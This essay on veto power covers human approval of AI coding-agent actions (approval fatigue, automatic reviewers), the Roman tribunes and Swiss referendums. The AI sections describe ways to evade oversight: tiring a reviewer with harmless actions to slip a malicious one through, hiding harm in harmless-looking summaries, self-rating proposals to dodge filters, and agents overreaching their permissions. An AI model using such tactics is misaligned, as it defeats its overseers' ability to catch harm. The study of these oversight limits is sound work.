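Unlike the veto holders in the last section, who lacked knowledge but gave every proposal their full attention, people who supervise machines are often inattentive. In the 1990s psychologists who studied pilots began to write about automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when better evidence is available. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Participants with a computer aid that was usually right monitored the task less well than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

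People may not get better at reviewing what machines propose with practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have the same effect on the people who approve their actions. It adds that if developers train agents on human approval, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The paper is a position paper and contains no new data.

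In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on a person to check what a government algorithm recommends. He concluded from the available research that people mostly can't do this job. He also argued that such policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the errors. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit their case to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

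### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is the kind of rule Green criticised. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Under another article, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

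These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had entered into force and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

On paper, Article 14 gives overseers a strong veto, since they may reverse an output as well as refuse it. But it only requires that they be able to do so. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad outputs they catch, which is the evidence Green wanted to see first.

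### How often people refuse

Coding agents are not normally high-risk systems under the Act, but their makers have published the most useful recent figures on human approval. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, write software and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, they work much like Schulman's leash, asking for approval before running a command that might do damage.

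Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Counting refusals is therefore as poor a guide here as it was for presidents. Distinguishing careful from careless approval requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

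Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, since only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI classifier that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six commands that the checker would have allowed, so requiring consent from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

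The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many things check them less carefully. Some of the drop may have another cause, because testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous command.

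The overall rate is probably lower than it would be for people doing real work, because these testers had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do much harm. Anthropic also published the study to support a feature it was making the default. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve without reading, but weaker evidence of how often they do it when they care about the result.

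Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

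Experience seems to make people less willing to approve each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work instead of reading each request, which could be a better use of their time as long as the agent does nothing irreversible before they notice.

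### A reviewer who tires

If reviewer fatigue is real, sending reviewers more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 possible actions of a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests handled reaches a set capacity. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60 per cent at the 45th request and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

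| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each additional approval request gives the reviewer a chance to stop the proposed action but leaves her less attention for later requests. Past a certain point, the lost attention increases the danger more than the extra check reduces it.

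No human took part in the simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer could deal with the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones to the end of the queue would do no damage in this model. An agent that has to wait for each approval can't sort its requests that way.

A proposer can also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan hid one malicious action in a stream of harmless ones sent to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it sent only 26 per cent, the attacker needed more than about 100 harmless actions to have any chance of approval. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind warned of real attacks of this kind, and of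 harmful actions presented in harmless-looking summaries.

In Turan's model, the reviewer never makes a mistake while she is fresh, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. If real approvers resemble those testers, asking them less often will help much less than it does in the model, because most of the failure is there from the start.

People may also disagree about which actions to refuse. Turan used three AI personas in place of human reviewers to label the 125 actions. The cautious persona called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real people might agree more or less than this, but observers will sometimes disagree about whether an approval shows fatigue or good sense.

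### A thousand proposals a day

Even a reviewer who never tired would run out of time. Suppose a firm's AI systems make 1,000 proposals a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours, so the firm would need more than four people working eight hours each without a break. One person working those eight hours would have about 29 seconds per proposal.

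The firm could review a random sample, or only the proposals with the highest stakes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 proposals are bad, and a filter puts nine of them among the 50 it rates most serious. Anthropic and OpenAI report similar detection rates in their main tests. The table compares an attentive reviewer, who stops 80 per cent of the bad proposals she reads, with one who stops 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did.

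| What the reviewer reads | Time needed | Bad proposals she sees | Stopped if attentive | Stopped if like the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 10 | 8 | 1.4 |
| A random 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The 50 rated most serious | 1 hour 40 minutes | 9 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

Reviewing a random sample of 100 of the day's 1,000 proposals saves nine-tenths of the reviewing time but misses, on average, nine-tenths of the bad proposals. On about one day in three, the sample contains no bad proposals. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the proposer goes wrong, and it can deter a proposer who fears a penalty. But it is a very weak veto, because the other 900 proposals take effect unread.

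Choosing what to review by its stakes works far better, and it may also make the reviewer more attentive. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In the example, the filter raises the share of bad proposals in what she reads from 1 per cent to 18 per cent.

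The industry has largely settled on reserving human review for riskier actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk everyday actions should be "frictionless" and that higher-risk ones should stop for review. In a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

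How well the veto works then depends on the filter. It will miss a harmful proposal that looks routine, and it may miss a series of small steps. A proposer that sets the filter can also avoid the veto by rating its own proposals as minor.

### Which remedies work?

Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI cut the number of requests for human approval. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed area of the computer, and a second AI agent reviews any action it proposes to take outside. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within the company, 720 required leaving the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked a person. If a person spent two minutes on each request, reviewing all 720 would take 24 hours, while reviewing three would take six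 minutes.

A person with three requests has time to think about them, but she sees only actions that the AI reviewer has already refused, not the ones it wrongly approves. The AI reviewer therefore holds the veto over nearly every action. AI reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI's stopped 90.3 per cent of the overreaching actions in an artificial test set. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands, and warn that a model with hidden intentions could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. An earlier version of Anthropic's checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. Anthropic called the switch to automated checking "arguably a regression" for users who had been reviewing every action carefully.

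Anthropic nevertheless made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some experimental evidence supports making people think before they accept a recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. One was to have people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice. People given these designs relied less on wrong advice than those who simply got an explanation with it, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Since some users already skip permission requests, people would probably turn such designs off if they could.

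Schulman's quiz would check whether the approver has understood the proposal. If each quiz took five minutes, 1,000 proposals a day would require 83 hours of quizzes, while three would require 15 minutes, so the quiz is practical only when there are few proposals. Even with enough time, if the proposer writes both the explanation and the quiz, a perfect score shows only that the approver has learned what the proposer chose to teach. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related measure, asking approvers what evidence would change their minds, but they report no trial of it on people who supervise AI agents.

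They also suggest planting known errors among the real proposals to see whether the approver catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester, and a firm could do it all the time. This seems the most promising remedy, because it would produce the evidence Green asked for and show when an approver needs a rest. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge, and an employer could easily use the results to judge people's performance.

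### When refusal works

People sometimes catch errors. Anthropic drew its 52 cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the human veto worked in at least some of them. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, against 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted. A rejection doesn't always mean that the user has found an error, though, since they may only want a different approach.

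The best-known case dates from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He had only one decision to make and could check the alarm against a source outside the system that raised it. Someone who approves two hundred requests a day usually has neither advantage.

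## What became of the Roman tribunes' veto?

Someone who vetoes a bad proposal still depends on other people to respect the veto. Rome's tribunes of the plebs, the officials who protected the common people, relied on that respect for more than four centuries. They commanded no troops, yet they could stop the acts of magistrates who did. For most of the office's history they could also propose laws, so they only partly fit Montesquieu's use of them as his example of the power of rejecting. The exception was about a decade in the first century BC, when the dictator Sulla reduced the office to little more than a veto.

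### How the office began

The traditional story comes from Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), written more than four and a half centuries after the event. In 494 BC, plebeian soldiers angry about debt wanted to be free of their military oath. They considered killing the consuls, the two yearly heads of government, but decided that a crime could not dissolve a religious obligation. Instead they walked out to a hill, later called the Sacred Mount, three miles from the city, where they built a camp and stayed for some days without attacking anyone.

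The patricians, Rome's hereditary upper class, feared what would happen if a foreign war broke out. The Senate sent Menenius Agrippa to tell the soldiers a fable in which the hands, mouth and teeth refuse to feed an idle belly and then waste away. After negotiations, the plebeians got their own magistrates, whom nobody was allowed to harm and who could protect people against the consuls. No patrician could hold the office. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, thought the Senate gave way because it saw that such a conflict would end in its own economic ruin.

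Much of this is doubtful. Livy reports that earlier writers disagreed about which hill the plebeians went to and whether they created two tribunes or five. Koptev (2018), in *The Making of Plebeian Secessions in Roman Historiography*, questions whether the withdrawal happened at all. He notes that the plebeians supposedly left over debt but came back with a new office, which could not save a debtor under Rome's earliest law code. He thinks later historians built the story partly from an annual festival, when the consuls led soldiers and large crowds to a mountain outside Rome. His explanation is speculative, but the remedy does not fit the grievance. The story also took its final form after 133 BC, when poor soldiers and their farms were a current political issue. It is therefore safer evidence of what later Romans thought the tribunate rested on than of what happened in 494 BC.

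### What a tribune could do

The tribunes' oldest power was aid to individuals (*auxilium*). A citizen whom a magistrate was about to arrest or flog could call on a tribune to step between them. Tribunes therefore had to be within reach, and Koptev notes that they could not leave Rome for even a whole day. Their power ended at the first milestone outside the city, so they could not protect citizens from a general in the field. Thommen (1988), in *Das Bild vom Volkstribunat in Ciceros Schrift über die Gesetze*, adds that a tribune had no duty to help, and that members of the upper class also benefited from this protection.

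The tribunes' power to stop a magistrate from acting grew into *intercessio*, a veto over official acts in general, including bills and Senate decrees. The Senate could not override it.

Both powers depended on the tribune's inviolability. By tradition, the plebeians had sworn to kill anyone who physically harmed a tribune. The offender became *sacer*, forfeit to the gods, and his property went to the goddess Ceres. A consul with armed attendants could have pushed a tribune aside, but he would have had to fear every plebeian who took the oath seriously. The tribunes could also prosecute. Mommsen retells the legend of the aristocrat Coriolanus, who in one version wanted to stop the sale of state corn until the hungry people gave up the tribunate. This was an early attempt to end a veto by withholding something its holders needed. The tribunes impeached him, and he fled.

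Tribunes also convened an assembly of the plebs and put bills to it. From about 287 BC, under the law of the dictator Hortensius, the bills it passed bound all Romans. The ordinary tribunate was therefore far more than a bare veto, since a tribune could propose laws for the whole state. Steel (2014), in *The Roman senate and the post-Sullan res publica*, ranks the tribunate as by far the most important means of holding the Senate to account, because tribunes could veto its decisions, legislate and open enquiries. Among citizens' other protections, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, mentions courts that officials did not control and often riotous protest in the forum.

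In Livy's account, the tribunes started with little more than the right to protect people. They gained the power to legislate for everyone two centuries later, after the plebeians had again withdrawn from the city, this time to the Janiculum hill. If the tradition is right, the plebeians won both the veto and the right to propose by withdrawing.

A veto could sometimes help to force a proposal through, if it covered something the other side needed. Livy writes in his sixth book that two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, proposed opening the consulship to plebeians, and their fellow tribunes vetoed it. The two responded by vetoing the election of Rome's chief magistrates for five years, and in 367 BC they got their law. Few historians believe Rome went five years without magistrates, but the bargaining makes sense. The patricians were content to see a new law blocked, since the old one stayed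 in place, but they needed elections for the city to have a government.

### One tribune against nine

According to tradition, the number of tribunes rose to ten in 457 BC. Each could use the veto alone, even against another tribune's bill. Having more tribunes made it easier for a citizen to find one willing to help, but harder to pass a law, since any one of them could block it. Members of the Polish parliament later held a similar individual veto.

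Suppose each tribune has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to block a popular bill for the Senate, independently of the others. With two tribunes, the proposer faces one colleague and a 10 per cent risk of a veto. With ten, he faces nine colleagues, and the risk is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. The Senate could therefore often stop a tribune's bill without controlling most of the tribunes. In Livy's second book, the patrician Appius Claudius recommends this approach to the Senate in 480 BC. He says that one tribune is enough against all the rest, and that there will always be one who wants to defeat a colleague and earn the gratitude of the better sort. Livy or an earlier writer probably made up the speech, but the advice matches later practice well. Thommen finds that in the last century of the Republic, colleagues' vetoes became an important means for the Senate to oppose popular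 bills, though they often failed.

The orator and former consul Cicero treated this as a merit in *de Legibus*, a dialogue from the late 50s BC. He argued that any group of ten tribunes will include at least one who keeps his senses. He also thought that the people behave better with a leader than without one, because a leader knows he is taking a personal risk. He was answering his brother Quintus, who complains earlier in the dialogue that the office arose from civil strife and had produced more of it since.

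Some modern historians take Cicero's side further and describe the tribunate as a safety valve that served the ruling class. Russell (2015), in *The tribunate of the plebs as a magistracy of crisis*, doubts this. Cicero gave Quintus an unusually long speech and never fully answered it, and in his other works he usually treated tribunes as troublemakers. He is unlikely to have worried so much about an office that reliably served men like him. Russell also warns that the apparent harmony before 133 BC may reflect thin sources. Both views can be partly right, since one tribune could serve the Senate while another attacked it.

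### Octavius and Gracchus

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to limit how much public land one person could occupy and to give the rest to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, encouraged by most of the Senate, vetoed the bill. According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, Octavius held some of this land himself, and Gracchus offered to use his own money to compensate him. Octavius refused. Gracchus then halted public business and sealed the treasury, but Octavius still would not withdraw his veto.

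Finally Gracchus asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office. The assembly's 35 tribes each had one vote. When 17 had voted for removal, one short of a majority, Gracchus stopped the count and begged his colleague to give way. Octavius refused, the next tribe voted against him, and Gracchus's attendants dragged him from the platform. The land bill then passed.

In a speech Plutarch gives him, Gracchus defends the removal by arguing that a tribune who attacked the Capitol, Rome's most sacred hill, would be a bad tribune, but one who attacks the power of the people is no tribune at all. The Greek historian Polybius, writing before 133, had likewise said that tribunes must always do what the people want. Russell takes this as a sign that Gracchus was appealing to an accepted view of the office. She also cites Ernst Badian's argument that the real break with custom was Octavius's veto,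 because he maintained it against a clear popular demand.

Plutarch also records an objection to Gracchus. An elderly senator, Titus Annius, asked whether, if Gracchus tried to humiliate him and another tribune came to his aid, Gracchus would remove that tribune too. Gracchus reportedly had no answer. If the people can remove a tribune whenever he annoys a majority, he can't protect anyone the majority dislikes, but if they can't remove him, the Senate can use his veto against them. Political theorists who propose a modern people's tribunate also have to choose between these risks.

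Separating the tribune's powers might reduce them. Annius was asking about aid to one person, while Octavius had blocked a law. An assembly could keep the power to overrule vetoes of its own legislation and leave tribunes free to protect individuals from officials. The Romans never separated the powers this way. In 67 BC the tribune Aulus Gabinius proposed a bill giving the general Pompey a huge command against pirates, and a colleague, Trebellius, vetoed it. Gabinius started a vote to remove Trebellius, who held out until 17 tribes had voted and then withdrew his veto.

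Gracchus's own inviolability did not save him. When he stood for a second term, a crowd of senators and their followers beat him and some 300 of his supporters to death. Under the old oath, their leader, Scipio Nasica, should have been an outlaw, but he left for Asia and never stood trial. Thommen observes that the tribunes of the late Republic no longer had a plebeian following ready to avenge attacks on them. An angry crowd could still threaten a senator, but it wasn't the citizen army that, in the traditional story, had frightened the Senate by refusing to serve.

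### Sulla's veto-only tribunate

Sulla had a personal reason to dislike tribunes' laws. In 88 BC the tribune Sulpicius had passed one that transferred a military command from him to his rival Marius. Sulla marched on Rome and won the command back. In about 81 BC, when he returned as dictator after a civil war, he rewrote the rules of the tribunes' office.

| What a tribune could do | Before Sulla | Under Sulla | After 70 BC |
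|---|---|---|---|
| Protect individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veto official acts | Yes | Yes, perhaps with a heavy fine for misuse | Yes |
| Propose laws | Yes | No, or only with the Senate's approval | Yes |
| Go on to higher office | Yes | Not until 75 BC | Yes |

An ancient summary of one of Livy's lost books reports that Sulla took away the tribunes' right to propose laws entirely, but Mommsen thought he only revived his own rule of 88 BC, which required the Senate to approve a bill before the people voted on it. That would have been a smaller change than it looks, because in Mommsen's account the Senate had already regularly used vetoes to block bills it had not discussed first. A surviving inscription records a law that tribunes proposed on the Senate's advice, but historians disagree about whether the law dates from before or after 70 BC.

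Caesar later wrote that Sulla had left the veto unrestricted. Mommsen accepted that it survived but thought that a tribune who misused it faced a ruinous fine. His view fits Cicero's report, in a speech of 70 BC, that a court had ruined the former tribune Quintus Opimius for vetoing something in breach of Sulla's law. Cicero is probably the better witness, because Caesar was accusing his enemies of treating tribunes worse than Sulla had and so had a motive to make Sulla look mild.

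On either reading, tribunes could no longer put a law to the people on their own initiative. The ban on higher office, which Mommsen compared to the old patrician rules, made the post unattractive to ambitious politicians. Tribunes could still aid individuals, a power Sulla had left alone, and Thommen cites two appeals to them from these years. One came from Gaius Antonius, a nobleman whom Greeks had sued for plundering them, so the power could protect a powerful man from his victims.

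Steel argues that senators now had little reason to fear scrutiny of their conduct, and she links this to the conspicuous corruption in the courts and the Senate during the 70s. The tribunes' weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Sulla had also handed the juries to senators, and Rome had no working censors to expel members from the Senate. Still, a tribune who could only veto could not start an enquiry into something the Senate preferred to leave alone.

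The reform lasted about ten years. In 75 BC the consul Gaius Aurelius Cotta carried a law that let former tribunes hold higher office again, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored the remaining powers. *Roman Politics in the 70s b.c.* (2014) counts the tribunes' powers among the decade's main policy disputes, along with the corn supply and the role of the Senate. The historian Sallust wrote a speech for the tribune Licinius Macer, who campaigned to restore the powers. In it, Macer calls his own position the empty semblance of an office and urges the people to stop giving their blood in the nobles' wars, repeating the old threat to withhold military service.

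Cicero attributed Pompey's decision to prudence, reasoning that the people had wanted this power so badly before they had it that they would not do without it once they had known it. Pompey also had something to gain, and in 67 and 66 BC tribunes carried the laws that gave him his greatest commands.

Consuls proposed both of the laws that restored the tribunes' powers. The tribunes could make speeches and stir up the voters, but they could not propose a bill to restore their own right to propose bills, at least without the Senate's approval. They regained that right because two very powerful men wanted them to have it. The tribunate under Sulla's restrictions therefore shows that officials with only a veto can regain the power to propose, but the tribunes needed an ally who already had that power.

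### The vetoes of 49 BC

By the late 50s BC, Julius Caesar had commanded an army in Gaul for nearly a decade. His opponents wanted him to give up his command and come home as a private citizen, which would have exposed him to prosecution. In 50 BC the tribune Curio blocked their attempts to replace him and demanded that Pompey give up his command too. The Senate had previously been the only buyer of tribunes' vetoes, but several ancient writers say that Caesar bought Curio's support by paying the tribune's enormous debts.

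In early January 49 BC, the Senate supported a motion to declare Caesar an enemy of the state unless he dismissed his army by a fixed date. Two tribunes, Mark Antony and Quintus Cassius, vetoed it. The Senate then passed an emergency decree instructing the magistrates to protect the state from harm. The tribunes took this as a threat to their lives and fled to Caesar, who crossed the Rubicon, the boundary of his province, and marched on Italy.

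In his history of the war, Caesar says he complained to his soldiers that his enemies had suppressed by force a veto that even Sulla had left alone. He listed the tribunes' rights among his reasons for fighting. The Senate had indeed overridden a veto, but Caesar also had an army and a career to protect, and later that year he overrode a tribune himself. Lucius Metellus tried to stop him from taking money out of the treasury in Rome, and Plutarch says that Caesar threatened to kill him and took the money. Caesar's account mentions the obstruction but not the threat.

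In 44 BC two tribunes, Marullus and Flavus, removed a royal headband from one of Caesar's statues and arrested people who had hailed him as king. Caesar used Gracchus's method and had another tribune propose a law that removed them from office, but unlike Gracchus he controlled the army as well as the assembly.

### The power without the office

The emperor Augustus, Caesar's heir, was legally a patrician and so could not be a tribune. He had held the tribunes' inviolability since 36 BC, and in 23 BC he received their power for life without the office. He could now veto, protect citizens, summon the Senate and propose laws without ever standing for election. Unlike the ten tribunes, who served for one year and had equal powers, he shared the power only with partners he had chosen. Thommen describes how rulers from Caesar onwards took over the prestige of inviolability after it had been detached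 from the tribunes' office.

Augustus controlled most of the legions and could have ruled without the tribunician power, but it gave him a respectable way to rule. The historian Tacitus wrote that Augustus chose the title so that he could stand above every other authority without calling himself king or dictator. It also presented him as the protector of the common people, whom the tribunes had originally protected from men as powerful as he was.

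Rome still appointed ten ordinary tribunes a year, and they could still legally help citizens and veto decrees. But few senators wanted the job, and the biographer Suetonius says that Augustus sometimes had to fill it from the class below. Nobody had repealed the veto, but the plebeians no longer had an army to withdraw or an oath that anyone feared, so a tribune who opposed the emperor could expect no help from them.

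In AD 66 the emperor Nero wanted the Senate to condemn Thrasea Paetus, a senator known for his independence. According to Tacitus, a young tribune named Arulenus Rusticus offered to veto the decree. Thrasea told him not to, because the veto would be fatal to Rusticus and would not save Thrasea.

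## What do Swiss and Italian voters gain from being able to strike down laws?

Voters in Switzerland and Italy can strike down laws that their parliaments have passed. They avoid the risk that the tribune Rusticus would have faced, because the ballot is secret and the state carries out the result. Parliament writes nearly all the laws in both countries, but voters have some power beyond the veto. The Swiss can also propose changes to their constitution, and Italians have learned to make new law by deleting words from existing laws.

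### The Swiss optional referendum

Since 1874, Swiss voters have been able to demand a vote on a new federal law, normally before it takes effect. According to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a factsheet from the Swiss parliament, a challenge needs 50,000 signatures, or the support of eight of the 26 cantons, within 100 days of the law's publication. A simple majority of those who vote then decides whether the law stands, whatever the turnout. The referendum is called "optional" because a vote takes place only if someone challenges the law.

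Challenging a Swiss law used to be harder, because the original requirement of 30,000 signatures was between 4 and 5 per cent of an all-male electorate, while 50,000 is now about 1 per cent. Voters nevertheless rejected five of the first seven laws they voted on, between 1875 and 1877, according to Parlamentsdienste's *Erste Referenden*. In 1876 and again in 1877 they rejected a tax on men exempt from military service, and a third version took effect unchallenged in 1878. By the end of 1931 they had rejected 26 of 40 challenged laws.

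*Politics* (2024), from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office (FSO), counts 209 optional referendums up to March 2024, in which voters upheld 58 per cent of the laws. Ten more took place by the end of November 2026, and voters rejected four of those laws, all in autumn 2024. That makes about 92 rejections in 219 votes. Some results were very close. In September 2025, voters upheld the law creating an electronic identity card by 1,384,586 votes to 1,363,362, according to the Swiss government's official result (Bundesrat, 2026).

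These figures leave out the laws that nobody challenged. The parliamentary factsheet gives numbers for four recent parliaments.

| Parliament | Acts open to an optional referendum | Acts voted on | Acts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 241 | 7 | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | 247 | 12 | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 204 | 12 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 244 | 21 | 8 |
| Total | 936 | 52 | 18 |

Voters rejected about a third of the acts they voted on, but only 2 per cent of those they could have challenged. No referendum can be held on nearly half of parliament's acts, including the federal budget, or on the government's own ordinances.

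### Neidhart's thesis

The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum matters mainly because it changes laws before parliament passes them. The Swiss government consults cantons, parties, employers and unions on important bills. A group that could force a vote and might win it can ask for concessions at that stage, so the final law is often a compromise that no strong group wants to fight. Neidhart thought this had turned Switzerland into a democracy of negotiation.

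Suppose a bill is worth 10 to the majority in parliament, and a farmers' union could force a referendum with a 40 per cent chance of defeating it. The bill is then worth 6 on average, so the majority should be willing to make concessions worth up to 4 to keep the union from forcing the vote. Voters who have no organisation can't make such a threat, so they get nothing from the negotiation unless they share the interests of a group that can.

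Many historians explain the composition of the Swiss government in a similar way. Catholic conservatives helped defeat a series of laws in the 1880s, and in 1891 the governing Radicals gave them their first seat in the cabinet.

Neidhart's thesis is difficult to test because the number of challenges, like the number of presidential vetoes, doesn't show how much the veto changes legislation. The rejection rate was 65 per cent before 1932 and has been about 37 per cent since, which fits the thesis. So does the small number of challenges, even though signatures are now easier to collect. But the state also passes many more technical laws today, which few people would ever want to vote on.

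In 1992, Ellen Immergut compared health policy in France, Sweden and Switzerland and found that Swiss doctors and other interest groups had used the threat of a referendum to limit public health insurance. DeFacto's *Fluch oder Segen* reports that since 1971, the Swiss parliament has passed a growing number of measures to extend gender equality, and opponents have challenged a falling share of them. Parliament may have learned to satisfy opponents in advance, but public opinion on women's rights also changed a great deal over the period.

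Lars Feld and John Matsusaka had a better comparison, because only some cantons require a popular vote on large spending projects. Using data from 1980 to 1998, they estimated that the requirement lowered cantonal spending by 19 per cent at the median threshold. Their estimate combines projects that voters rejected with projects that governments never proposed, and only the effect of the unproposed projects supports Neidhart's argument.

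The negotiations may also work less well than they did in 1970. Pascal Sciarini, Manuel Fischer and Denise Traber compared important decisions of the early 2000s with those of the 1970s, and found that consultation before a bill reaches parliament had become less important and parliament more important. With more polarised parties, a bill is more likely to still have a determined opponent when it leaves parliament. The rise to 21 votes in the latest full parliament is consistent with this. Neidhart was probably right that the threat changes laws, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

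### What the power to propose adds

Since 1891, Swiss voters have also been able to propose specific amendments to the constitution. An initiative now needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months, and it passes if it wins majorities of both voters and cantons. According to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Gesetzgebung*, citizens have no such right for ordinary laws, so campaigners use initiatives to put even minor rules into the constitution. In November 2026, voters approved an initiative against noisy fireworks.

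By March 2024, Swiss voters had accepted only 11 per cent of 231 initiatives. But an initiative lets voters change a policy that parliament wants to keep, which a veto cannot do. In the bargaining example, a veto holder who wanted policy at 40 was stuck at 60 because the proposer refused to go lower. Swiss voters in that position could propose 40 themselves, and parliament could not veto the initiative if they accepted it. In March 2024 they used an initiative to give pensioners a thirteenth monthly payment each year, against the advice of both government and parliament.

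Voters who can both propose and strike down laws can approve a benefit and then reject a tax meant to fund it. Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026) reports that 55.2 per cent of voters rejected an increase in value-added tax meant to help fund the new pension payment. The payment will cost more than 4 billion francs a year at first, and the tax would have raised 1.4 billion. Voters may have preferred another source of funding, but parliament now has to find one they will accept.

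An initiative can also change the law without passing, because parliament may put a counter-proposal on the same ballot or pass a law that meets some of the campaigners' demands. In March 2026, 54.4 per cent of voters rejected an initiative to protect cash, while 73.4 per cent accepted parliament's own version, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026). On the same day, 54.3 per cent approved a law to tax married couples separately. gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX* (2026) explains that parliament had passed this law in response to an initiative from the women's section of the Liberal party, and that both cantons and citizens had then challenged it.

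Swiss voters have used initiatives to expand their veto power. In 1921 they extended it to long-term treaties. In the 1930s parliament often avoided referendums by declaring its measures urgent. In 1949 50.7 per cent of voters approved an initiative to restrict this practice, against the wishes of parliament and government. Parliament can still put an urgent law into force at once, but if the law is to last more than a year and enough people challenge it, it lapses after a year unless voters have approved it. Voters upheld the Covid-19 law three times under this rule. Sulla's tribunes, by contrast, had to wait for a consul to propose restoring their powers.

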